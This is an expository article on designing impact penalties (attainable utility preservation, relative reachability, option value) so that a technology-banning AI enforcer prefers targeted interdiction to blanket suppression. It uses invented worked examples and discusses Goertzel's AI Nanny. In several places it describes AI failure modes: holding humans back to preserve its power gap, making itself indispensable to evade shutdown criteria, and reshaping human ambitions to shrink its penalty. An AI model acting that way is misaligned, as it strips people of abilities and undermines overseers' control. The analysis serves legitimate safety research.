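# Penalizing a technology-banning AI for reducing human capabilities and options

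## Why an AI enforcing a ban might suppress too much, and how a penalty could change its choice

An AI whose task is to stop anyone from building or using a banned technology, here called the enforcer, can use targeted interdiction or blanket suppression. Targeted interdiction stops the banned act and leaves nearly everything else possible, while blanket suppression removes the general knowledge, tools or industry from which people could build the banned thing. People who live under the ban have good reason to want targeted interdiction. An enforcer that counts only whether the ban holds and what resources enforcement uses has no such reason, and it may need fewer resources for blanket suppression. A proposed safeguard is to subtract points for every loss of human ability from the same score that measures the enforcer's success, which gives it a reason to prefer targeted interdiction.

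Nobody has built such an enforcer. The nearest thing to a blueprint is a proposal for a more ambitious machine, the "AI Nanny".

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) imagined a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its job would be to delay the Singularity until people understood how to go through it safely. The Singularity is a runaway growth of machine intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a smarter one. Goertzel called the idea of such a system odious, as government is odious, but argued that the alternatives were worse because nobody can halt technology, it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and people are losing the ability to monitor it.

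Goertzel gave the machine seven goals. It must help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, housing and computers. It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It must stop people from developing any technology that could keep it from meeting its other goals. The remaining four goals restrain the machine. It is strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It must also stay open to thoughtful people who suspect that it has misread its goals.

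The mandate on threatening technologies can lead the AI to suppress too much, because almost anything that makes people more capable could one day threaten a machine whose job is to restrain them. Examples include private encryption, independent chip factories, and a generation of very good computer science students. The mandate sets no minimum likelihood for the threat and no limit on how far off it can be.

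Goertzel's replies to his critics also suggest that the Nanny might suppress too much. Asked how it would recognize a new technology smarter than itself, he pointed to the gap in intelligence and compared the Nanny to a bright person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. Asked whether it would grab resources and power, as Steve Omohundro had argued AI systems tend to, he answered that the argument covers AIs competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny's goals would include staying smarter and more powerful than any human for the 200 years. But another of its goals keeps it from making itself much smarter, so if people start to catch up, holding them back is the main way left to preserve the gap.

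These safeguards help somewhat. The majority test would probably catch an order to close every university, but it would do less against a slow tightening of licenses for laboratory equipment, which most people would not bother to oppose even if they knew about it. The mandate against scarcity protects comfort more than ability, since a population can be healthy, well fed and supplied with computers but no longer know how to design a vaccine. Goertzel conceded that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution, and he replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after switching the machine on, when it would be too late to undo it.

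This is a problem for the proposal by its own standards, because Goertzel wanted human research to continue. The 200 years were meant to give people time to learn, under the Nanny's protection, what sort of Singularity they wanted, and his argument assumes that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. Yet nothing in the goal list rewards the Nanny for keeping people able to do that research. This omission matters even more in his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), which also allows for a Nanny that permanently prevents the Singularity.

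In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers thought that the idea of a Nanny AI deserved serious consideration but doubted that anyone could build one in time. He argued that a Nanny is harder to make than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so an ordinary AI one level higher should already exist by the time the Nanny is ready. He raised this as a problem for the plan's feasibility, but it also bears on suppression, because an enforcer that expects rivals to overtake it has the most to gain from slowing down the whole field.

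### Fine-grained and broad relinquishment

People were arguing about how much of a dangerous technology to give up a decade before the Nanny was proposed. Bill Joy, cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" of research on self-replicating technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The inventor Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared much of Joy's fear. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he rejected abandoning whole fields and argued instead for "fine-grained" relinquishment.

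His examples were narrow rules that left the rest of nanotechnology unrestricted. One was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, that engineers should not develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-replicating devices that carry their own copying instructions, so that each device would have to fetch them from a secure central server.

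Kurzweil's argument against the broad version starts from the claim that the same science produces both the benefits and the dangers. He quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had written that modern technology is a unified system from which one cannot remove only the bad parts. Kaczynski concluded that all of it should be abandoned. Kurzweil accepted the premise but rejected that conclusion, because cancer patients would lose their treatments. He added that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave deadly expertise to the least responsible practitioners, including terrorists. He said that he and Joy differed only on granularity, meaning how much technology has to be given up along with the dangerous part.

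Kurzweil offered the computer virus as a reassuring example. People developed defenses against it without restricting computing in general, and he put the damage at well under a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. That is decent evidence that a narrow defense can work against a threat when an occasional miss is tolerable. It is much weaker evidence about pathogens, where a single miss may be the disaster. Kurzweil saw the difference and expected a far more intense response to lethal replicators, but a prediction of more effort leaves open how narrow the response would stay.

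Goertzel thought both selective and broad relinquishment would be hard to enforce. Causing destruction takes less and less money, education and intelligence, which makes selective relinquishment harder to police, and he doubted that Kurzweil's version of it could work without some form of AI Nanny. He also saw no practical way to achieve broad relinquishment, because if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely treat it as an opportunity. The Nanny was meant to make selective relinquishment enforceable. But a machine strong enough to enforce a selective ban worldwide is also strong enough to enforce a broad one, so it removes the practical obstacle to the broad relinquishment Joy wanted.

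### Why blanket suppression can be cheaper

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considered a technology that lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction. Narrow policing would require a state to intercept everyone who begins preparing to cause such destruction. Whether the state could do this depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible the steps are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behavior the state does not want to prohibit.

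Telling forbidden work from permitted work is likely to be the expensive part of enforcing a ban. Growing a forbidden virus looks much like growing a permitted one, so the enforcer has to watch every laboratory, understand what each is doing and investigate false alarms. If it closed all the laboratories, it would no longer have to make this distinction, because anyone still running one would be breaking the rules. Bostrom describes a form of very intensive surveillance in which every person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies the feed, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculated that if the price fell to around $140 per person a year, the whole world could have this for less than 1 percent of its GDP. A civilization that wants to survive can afford that, but it is still more than a trillion dollars a year for eight billion people, and an enforcer that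 counts its own running costs could save much of the money by having less to watch.

An enforcer that targets individual offenders would also miss some of them. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction if it were easy, and that no threat of punishment would deter them. That would be over 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. An enforcer that caught 99 of every 100 would miss about 80. Blanket suppression would stop those 80 without finding them, because nobody would sell them the equipment or teach them the method.

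Broad suppression also saves the enforcer more effort over time. A violator today can draw on a modern supply industry and a large pool of trained people. After a generation without either, a new violator starts with much less, so enforcement gets easier every year. Targeted interdiction doesn't get easier in this way, because it leaves people free to improve all their abilities, including their ability to hide violations.

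Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* uses the example "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which companies train AI, to convey how powerful an AI would have to be to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky said that he did not advocate this and that he chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. It is a clear example of blanket suppression, because film studios and weather forecasters would lose their chips too. Recognizing a chip is easier than recognizing a dangerous training run, but Yudkowsky thought that hunting down every GPU in a complicated open world would make the AI needlessly difficult to align, that is, to keep to its makers' intentions.

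There are serious arguments that blanket suppression would be difficult and harmful, including Kurzweil's point about underground work. Bostrom favored discouraging particular lines of research, such as laser methods for enriching uranium, but judged general relinquishment exceedingly unpromising. It would require inventive activity to nearly stop everywhere, and the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But an enforcer scored only on the ban would not count the harm that stagnation does to people. Kurzweil also assumes an authority that cannot see underground work, which the Nanny's surveillance is meant to detect. The argument that blanket suppression is easier for the enforcer therefore holds for some technologies and enforcers but not others, and it is strongest when the enforcer is powerful and the banned work closely resembles ordinary work.

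### What a penalty consists of

The terms used to describe the remedy come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to collect reward. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including which laboratories exist, what they stock, and who knows how to do what. An *action* is one thing the enforcer can do in that state, such as inspecting a laboratory or blocking an order. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The *reward* is the number that designers assign to taking an action in a state, and the system looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time.

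*Attainable utility* is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from the present situation if it tried. Someone who never wants to culture bacteria still loses attainable utility when doing so becomes impossible, because they might have wanted to later. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a penalty based on this quantity, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an AI for changing its own ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. An AI enforcing a ban affects other people's abilities, so its designers have to choose a list of *protected goals*, the possible human goals whose attainability the penalty protects. Ability can also be measured in other ways, such as empowerment, which is how much information, in bits, an agent's actions can carry into its future situation.

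*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits penalties of this type into two components. The *baseline* is the world against which change is measured, for example the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. The *deviation measure* is the formula that turns the difference from the baseline into a number. It might count only drops in attainability, or changes in either direction, as AUP does.

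That leaves the *penalty weight*, written λ (lambda), which is the number of points of enforcement success that the enforcer gives up to avoid one unit of measured loss. The whole construction is then

penalized score = score − λ × loss

and the enforcer picks the policy with the highest penalized score. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) finds one underlying structure in several concrete proposals for limiting an AI's side effects, and treats the choice of λ as one of the main difficulties they share. A larger λ makes the system more cautious, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes in its restatement of AUP. More caution is not always better, and a small example shows why.

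### Three policies and the working range of λ

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a ban forbids building one pathogen, and the AI enforcing it can choose among three policies. It can do nothing. It can use targeted interdiction, for example by screening orders of synthetic DNA for the pathogen's sequence and inspecting suspicious laboratories. Or it can use blanket suppression, shutting down DNA synthesis and most of microbiology.

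The score is 100 times the chance that the ban holds, minus the running cost. The deviation measure covers ten permitted goals, such as developing a vaccine or breeding a hardier crop. In the baseline, where the enforcer does nothing, people have a 0.90 chance of achieving each goal. Targeted interdiction lowers this to 0.85, because screening and inspections slow lawful work a little, and blanket suppression lowers it to 0.30. The measure adds up the drops across all ten goals, so one unit of loss equals one goal going from certain to impossible, or ten goals each losing 0.10.

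| Policy | Chance the ban holds | Running cost | Score | Chance of attaining each goal | Total loss | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 60 | 0.90 | 0 | 60 |
| Targeted interdiction | 0.97 | 5 | 92 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 92 − 0.5λ |
| Blanket suppression | 0.99 | 1 | 98 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 98 − 6λ |

The attainability figures leave out any effect the pathogen itself would have on people's plans, because the 100 points already represent that harm. Including it as lost options would count it twice.

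Without a penalty, blanket suppression wins by 98 to 92. Of that 6-point difference, 2 points come from better enforcement and 4 from lower running costs, so blanket suppression would win even if both policies enforced the ban equally well. The enforcer needs no hostility toward people to choose it, because their ten goals are not part of the score.

With the penalty included, targeted interdiction beats blanket suppression when 92 − 0.5λ is greater than 98 − 6λ. This means 5.5λ > 6, so λ must be above about 1.09. Targeted interdiction beats doing nothing when 92 − 0.5λ is greater than 60, so λ must be below 64. Between those two values, targeted interdiction is the enforcer's best choice. At λ = 10, it scores 87, against 60 for doing nothing and 38 for blanket suppression.

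The penalty fails if λ is too low or too high. With λ at 1, blanket suppression still wins, by 92 to 91.5, because the penalty is too small to cancel its slight advantage. With λ at 100, targeted interdiction scores only 42, so the enforcer does nothing, although the ban then has a 40 percent chance of failing. Turner and colleagues saw both failures in small simulated worlds, where low values of λ let harmful side effects back in and the agent never reached its goal with λ above 1. Their limit of 1 cannot be compared with the 64 here, because they first divided the penalty by a scaling factor.

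The range from 1.09 to 64 is wide because of the invented numbers. With these numbers, a designer could be wrong by a factor of ten and still land inside it. The lower end is the score advantage of blanket suppression over targeted interdiction, 6 points, divided by the extra loss it causes, 5.5 units. The upper end is the score advantage of targeted interdiction over doing nothing, 32 points, divided by its own loss of 0.5. If the designers made the ban worth 1,000 points instead of 100 and changed nothing else, the range would run from about 4.4 to 730, and a λ of 2, which works in the original example, would be too low to prevent blanket suppression.

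The measured loss from targeted interdiction matters most. If it is 4.0 instead of 0.5, because the measurement is poor or because violators have deliberately tied their work to protected goals, targeted interdiction is the best choice only when λ is between 3 and 8. If the measured loss is above about 5.05, no value of λ makes targeted interdiction the best choice, and the enforcer switches directly from blanket suppression to doing nothing as λ rises past about 6.3.

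## Which human goals and options the penalty should protect

The three-policy example assumed ten permitted goals. The choice of goals matters in a real penalty, because the enforcer would not be penalized for destroying any ability left off the list.

### Non-obstruction

One starting point is to protect every goal in some broad set. Alex Turner, the lead author of the paper that introduced AUP, proposed a test of this kind in 2020 and called it non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if switching it on leaves people no less able to achieve any goal in S:

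V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S

Here V_P(on) is people's attainable utility for P with the AI running: the payoff they can expect if they follow the best plan for P that real people would come up with, while the AI follows its own fixed policy. V_P(off) is the same quantity with the AI switched off, though it is hard to say what that world looks like if the banned technology might have wrecked it. If a laboratory license exists on paper but nobody can work out how to get one, people have lost the ability to do the work it permits.

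The AI doesn't need to know which goal people have. People's plans change with their goals, so an AI with a single policy can pass the test by leaving them enough control. For example, an AI enforcing a ban would pass by leaving the laboratories open, without guessing what the biologists will want to make in them.

Turner drew this as a graph, with possible goals on the horizontal axis and attainable utility on the vertical. A nearly flat curve shows what people can achieve with the AI off, and a second curve shows what they can achieve with it on. For an AI whose only goal is making paperclips, the second curve has a spike at paperclips and lies near zero elsewhere. For an AI that helps with most things but blocks torture, the second curve lies mostly above the first, with a deep dip at torture. A well-targeted ban would produce a narrow dip at the banned pathogen and leave the rest of the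 curve almost unchanged. Blanket suppression would lower the whole curve, or at least the large part that depends on microbiology.

The strict inequality is too demanding for an enforcer. Targeted interdiction in the three-policy example lowers each permitted goal from 0.90 to 0.85, so it fails the test for all ten. Turner allowed for a small decrease, and a tolerance of 0.05 would permit targeted interdiction while still ruling out blanket suppression. But a goal-by-goal test also rules out trades that most people would welcome. For example, an enforcer would fail if it published a laboratory method that greatly sped up nine goals but badly slowed the tenth. A penalty on total loss is more flexible. Turner also meant non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI systems, not as a rule for one to optimize.

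Carey and Everitt (2023) formalized the idea in *Human Control* for a simpler setting, where a person can ask an AI to shut down. Their definition uses a list of possible human utility functions, each paired with a description of how the person would behave if they held those values. The AI is non-obstructive if, for every entry, leaving it running serves the person at least as well as shutting it down. They call a person vigilant if the person asks for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue looks worse than stopping it. They prove that an AI obeys shutdown requests and makes sure the person is vigilant in the first place if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values that leaves the person vigilant.

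The theorem has a loophole that lets an enforcer count as non-obstructive by making itself indispensable. If the enforcer lets every human inspection agency collapse, shutting it down would leave the world undefended, so keeping it running would be better for almost any goal. Carey and Everitt's stronger standard adds a condition called caution, which requires that shutting the AI down never leaves people below a neutral level of expected utility. A penalty could provide part of this protection if the designers included people's ability to enforce the ban without the AI in the protected set.

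### The exception for the banned goal

Any effective enforcer obstructs the goal of building the pathogen, so S must exclude that goal. Stating this exception is easier than defining its boundary, which the designers can get wrong in several ways.

The designers might draw the penalty's exception too narrowly, for example by excepting only one exact genome. A virus with a genome of 10,000 letters has 30,000 variants that differ from it by a single letter, and many of them could be just as deadly. If the ban covers those variants but the exception doesn't, the enforcer is both rewarded and penalized for stopping them.

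They might also draw it too widely. An exception for "work on dangerous viruses" also covers research on vaccines against them, which the enforcer could then shut down without penalty. In the three-policy example, if a wide exception removes nine of the ten permitted goals from the list, the lowest λ that prevents blanket suppression rises from 1.09 to 10.9. At λ = 10, which was easily high enough before, blanket suppression now wins by 92 to 91.5. If the exception removes all ten goals, the penalty has no effect.

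Designers could make the second mistake without noticing it if they define the exception by the tools and skills that a harmful goal requires. Building the pathogen takes a DNA synthesizer, an incubator and some training in virology. An exception for anything that helps a person build the pathogen would cover all three, and the vaccine makers and crop breeders would lose their protection because they use the same equipment.

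A better rule applies the exception to a goal only if every way of achieving it includes the banned act. Breeding a hardier crop stays protected even though it needs the synthesizer, but selling samples of the pathogen loses protection. The rule still has some uncomfortable results. Researchers can't test a vaccine against the live pathogen, because that test includes the banned act, although the goal of having a vaccine stays protected as long as there is another way to achieve it. A violator who has gathered all the parts but not yet assembled them is also still pursuing a protected goal, because having the parts is not the banned act. The ban would therefore have to include the last few steps before completion, and each added step widens the exception a little.

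### Goals that nobody now holds

If designers filled the rest of S by asking people what they want protected, the list would be short and soon out of date. Carey and Everitt give an example of how an AI that serves people's present values can fail them later. Their chatbot manipulates its user, then works out what the user really values and acts on that, whatever the user asks for. This serves the user's original values well. But if those values change and the user just wants the chatbot to follow instructions, it gives them an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down.

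A stronger argument comes from the economics of choice. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose among sets of options now and pick one option from the set later. A person has a preference for flexibility if they rank every set at least as high as any smaller set inside it. If they knew what they would want, they could value a set by its best member and ignore the rest. Kreps let them strictly prefer a combined set to each of its parts, and proved that, given one further consistency condition, they behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a set A is then

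value(A) = the sum, over possible future tastes s, of the value of the best option in A according to s

Suppose a society is equally likely to end up caring mostly about vaccines or mostly about crops. If it cares about vaccines, a vaccine laboratory is worth 10 and a crop laboratory 2. If it cares about crops, they are worth 3 and 8. On its own, the vaccine laboratory has an expected value of 6.5 and the crop laboratory 5. Having both has an expected value of 9, because people can use whichever one they need. Closing the crop laboratory today therefore lowers the expected value by 2.5, even if nobody would currently choose to work in it.

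This doesn't require anyone to list their future tastes in detail. Nehring (1999) linked the preference for flexibility to situations where people expect something to come up but can't foresee what. A society that has banned one technology is in roughly this position, because it doesn't know what it will need from related technologies.

Economists had already studied a similar problem in decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, asked how to decide on a development that nobody can undo when its future costs are uncertain. Their answer was that preservation has an extra value, often called quasi-option value, because it lets people learn before they commit themselves. In the two-period version that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty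 and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out, it is

option value = expected value of the best choice made after learning − value of the choice that looks best on average beforehand

In an example with invented numbers, a planner who counts benefits to people as well as running costs is deciding whether to close down research on phages, viruses that kill bacteria. The research closely resembles the banned work and is expensive to monitor. Closing it saves 10 points in the first period and 30 in the second, but nobody can rebuild the field afterwards. The field is worth 100 points if antibiotics have failed by the second period and nothing otherwise, and the chance that they will have failed is 20 percent.

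| Plan | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Close the field now | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Keep it open in both periods | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Keep it open now, then decide | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 |

A planner who works only with averages compares 40 points for closing the field with 20 for keeping it open, and closes it. A planner who waits keeps the field open if antibiotics fail and closes it if they don't, which is worth 44 points. Closing is the best second-period choice on average and is worth 30 points, so the option value is 44 − 30 = 14. That is more than the 10 points saved by closing the field in the first period, so the field should stay open, even though it is most likely worthless and even if nobody wants phage treatments today.

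Option value in this sense is never negative, because someone who has waited can still make the choice they would have made earlier. Fisher derives this from Jensen's inequality and notes that it holds even if people don't dislike risk. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn by waiting as conditions for option value. If the phage field could reopen overnight, closing it would lose nothing. Designers could therefore give the most weight to abilities that are slow to recover, such as a research tradition whose last practitioners have retired, which may take decades to rebuild, and less to the use of a road that can reopen in a day.

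*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Evidence on the size of option value is thin. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. It also describes a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, in which the value of waiting to learn was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result is much evidence about laboratories. The closest match in theory is *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), which concludes that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful motive for conservation. Under some conditions, this uncertainty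 has the same effect as discounting future benefits less.

Keeping the field open may also cause irreversible harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, an open phage laboratory could train the person who builds the pathogen. If keeping the field open in the first period adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that loses 1,000 points, waiting is worth 34 points instead of 44, and closing the field at once is the better plan. Option value therefore supports a penalty for closing the field, but not an unlimited one.

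An enforcer could also try to lower its penalty by changing what people want. Option value depends on the chance that someone will come to care about a goal, and after a generation without microbiology, few children would think of becoming microbiologists. If the penalty used the enforcer's own forecasts of what people will want, the enforcer could lower it as well by discouraging an ambition as by keeping that ambition achievable. Attainable utility is harder to manipulate this way because it measures how well people could do *if they tried*. The designers could base the penalty on attainable utility and use option value only to weight each goal, fixing the weights before the enforcer starts work.

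### Counting options

Someone still has to decide what counts as one goal or one option. A designer can make the list longer or shorter without changing what it covers, by splitting or merging entries. Economists ran into this problem decades ago when they tried to measure freedom of choice.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms that look harmless:

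- Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom, namely none.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If a new option is added to two sets that both lack it, the order of the two sets doesn't change.

Together the axioms imply that one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it contains more options. For example, {a, b} and {c, d} offer equal freedom, whatever the four options are. The first axiom makes {a} and {c} equal, and adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {c, b}. In the same way, {b} and {d} are equal, and adding c to both makes {c, b} equal to {c, d}. Similar steps show that any two sets of the same size are equal, and the second axiom puts larger sets ahead of smaller ones.

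Pattanaik and Xu considered the result naive, and the third axiom is the most likely source of the problem. A person who can travel only by train and a person who can travel only in a blue car are equally unfree. If both are then offered a red car, the first gains a new way to travel while the second gains only a choice of color, but under the axiom they are still equally free.

An enforcer could exploit this by closing virology, genetics and vaccine development and publishing a catalogue of a thousand approved classroom experiments that differ only in the dye they use. By a simple count, people would have more options than before. The three-policy example has the same weakness if gains can cancel losses. Blanket suppression causes a loss of 6.0 units, so six trivial new goals, each going from impossible to certain, would bring the net loss to zero, and blanket suppression would score 98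 at every λ.

Counting only the drops prevents this trade, but trivial goals can still weaken the penalty if the designers average the losses. Suppose they add 990 trivial goals that no policy affects and divide the total loss by 1,000. The average loss is then 0.006 for blanket suppression and 0.0005 for targeted interdiction. At λ = 10, blanket suppression wins by almost the full 6 points, and λ would have to be above about 1,090 for targeted interdiction to win.

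Another objection to simple counting, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that a choice among several awful options gives a person little freedom worth having. Sen proposed also considering people's preferences. In *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994) characterized rankings based on both preferences and freedom of choice. A simple rule of this type compares the best option in each set and counts options only to break ties. That would be a poor rule for an enforcer, because the enforcer could remove everything except people's current favorite with almost no penalty.

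Combining the two considerations also makes it hard to keep the ranking consistent. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* finds that Sen's proposal gives a transitive ranking only if the person's own preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom. In a transitive ranking, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Without that agreement, the paper still obtains a weaker property, quasi-transitivity, which guarantees consistency only for strict comparisons. That isn't enough here, because an enforcer could make a series of small changes, each of which the ranking treats as no loss, and leave people in a situation that the ranking puts strictly below the one they started in.

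Some philosophers defend counting. Ian Carter argues that freedom is valuable apart from the value of any particular option, partly because nobody knows which options will matter. He would measure actions by their physical extent in space and time, so that describing one action in finer detail doesn't increase the total. This measure handles the dyes and the red car reasonably well, but it gives no special importance to small acts with large consequences, which make up most of microbiology.

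Another reply is to count kinds of options instead of single ones. In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a rule that sorts options into groups of similar ones and counts the groups, so the red car and the blue car count as one. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that this is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. The first is the old axiom about sets with a single option, and the other two take similarity into account.

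Kreps's formula handles both objections without counting options. An option adds value only if it improves the best choice under some possible future taste, so duplicates add nothing, and neither do options that no future taste would rank first. The thousand classroom experiments would be worth about as much as one. But the designers have to specify which future tastes are possible and how much weight each one gets. This still seems the better starting point for an enforcer, because anyone who reads the weights can at least see mistakes in them, while the same judgments are hard to see in a count, where they depend on how the options are described.

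### When the banned goal appears many times

The three-policy example shows how much damage duplicate goals do. Suppose the exception fails and the banned goal stays on the protected list as n separate variants. If the enforcer does nothing, the ban has a 0.40 chance of failing, so we assume a 0.40 chance of achieving each variant. Targeted interdiction lowers that chance to 0.03, and blanket suppression lowers it to 0.01. Each variant therefore adds 0.37 to the loss from targeted interdiction and 0.39 to the loss from blanket suppression.

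Targeted interdiction now beats blanket suppression when

92 − λ(0.5 + 0.37n) > 98 − λ(6 + 0.39n), which means λ > 6/(5.5 + 0.02n)

and it beats doing nothing when

92 − λ(0.5 + 0.37n) > 60, which means λ < 32/(0.5 + 0.37n)

| Variants of the banned goal (n) | λ must be above | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 64 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
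| 110 | 0.779 | 0.777 |

As the list of variants grows, the lower limit on λ hardly changes, because both kinds of enforcement block the variants almost equally well. The upper limit falls quickly, because each variant adds to the penalty for enforcing the ban at all. With 110 variants or more, no λ makes targeted interdiction the best choice. At λ = 10, doing nothing is already better with eight variants, scoring 60 against 57.4 for targeted interdiction.

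A single copy of the banned goal does little harm. With n = 1 and λ = 10, targeted interdiction scores 83.3, far ahead of the alternatives. Under a penalty, the exception therefore matters mainly because it removes the goal's thousands of near copies. The harm depends on how finely the list divides the banned goal compared with the permitted ones, so a list that describes pathogens letter by letter and vaccines in one word each is badly unbalanced. If the designers also split each permitted goal into m variants, the number of banned variants at which no λ works rises to about 110m.

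Grouping similar goals would bring n back down to 1, but the designers would still have to decide where the group ends. A chain of single-letter changes can lead from the banned virus to a harmless one, with each virus nearly identical to the one before it. If the group is too narrow, dangerous variants stay on the protected list, and if it is too broad, the enforcer can suppress harmless research without penalty.

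## The side-effect penalties and what they did in experiments

Researchers built and tested the first penalties on lost options between 2018 and 2021, using simple learning programs that moved around small grids. The aim was to prevent damage that designers had forgotten to rule out, such as a robot breaking vases as it crosses a room. None of the tests involved a ban. Relative reachability protects access to every state of the world, and the first version of AUP protects goals drawn at random, so neither needs a hand-picked list of goals.

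### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start with a number for how easily an agent can get from one state, x, to another state, y:

R(x; y) = the expected value of γ^N if the agent takes the best route

Here N is the number of steps on the route, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes distant states count for less. When γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0.

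The simplest penalty would be 1 − R(current state; baseline state), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But any irreversible action takes this to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability looks at all the other states too:

loss = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Because of the "max", the formula counts drops in reachability and ignores gains. In a world of 100 states, an action that makes 30 states unreachable, each of which had a reachability of 0.9, causes a loss of 0.27, while making only three of them unreachable causes a loss of 0.027. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus this loss times a weight. Krakovna and colleagues call the weight β, and it has the same function as λ.

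The agent learns the reachabilities as it explores. At first, it treats every state as unreachable from every other. Each time it moves, it updates the shortest route between every pair of states that the new step connects. This method assumes that an action always has the same result.

In one test, the shortest path to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where it would stay stuck, and a slightly longer path pushed it to the side. An agent with no penalty took the short path. An agent with the simple penalty did too, because it couldn't undo either push without ending up on a different side of the box from where it started, so both pushes received the maximum penalty. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer path, because a box in the corner makes many more future states unreachable.

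Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a hidden score for the behavior they wanted. The designers of an enforcer would have no such score. The method also compares every pair of states, which means a trillion pairs in a world with a million states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact measure was impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

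### Attainable utility preservation, with one penalty worked out

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of goals. The designers supply a task reward, an action that means doing nothing, and a set of auxiliary goals, each of which gives points for some states of the world. For auxiliary goal i, the quantity Q_i(s, a) is the total of discounted future points the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The penalty compares acting with doing nothing:

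penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

scale(s) = the sum over all i of Q_i(s, nothing)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The penalty includes a scaling term because the size of a goal's points is arbitrary. Without it, doubling the points for every auxiliary goal would double the penalty for an action, even though the action's effects would be the same.

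In an example with invented numbers, a robot stands directly above a crate. Pushing the crate down would move it into a corner permanently, but the robot could instead step right and walk around it. Each of three auxiliary goals gives 1 point per step, starting when the robot achieves it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that takes k steps to achieve is worth 10 × 0.9^k. Doing nothing for one step delays every goal by one step.

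| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push the crate | Step around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate against the left wall | 6.56 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Crate in the corner | 8.10 | 9.00 | 7.29 |
| Robot at its charger | 6.56 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

The penalty for pushing is 6.56 + 0.90 + 0.73 = 8.19. Dividing this by the scale, which is the sum of the first column (21.22), gives a scaled penalty of 0.39. At λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the robot loses 0.26 points for pushing. Stepping aside has a penalty of 0.73 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.27, so the robot loses only 0.07 points. The robot therefore has a reason to go around the crate, although nobody told it that crates matter. Of the 8.19 penalty for pushing, 1.63 comes from goals that pushing makes easier, because AUP counts changes in both directions.

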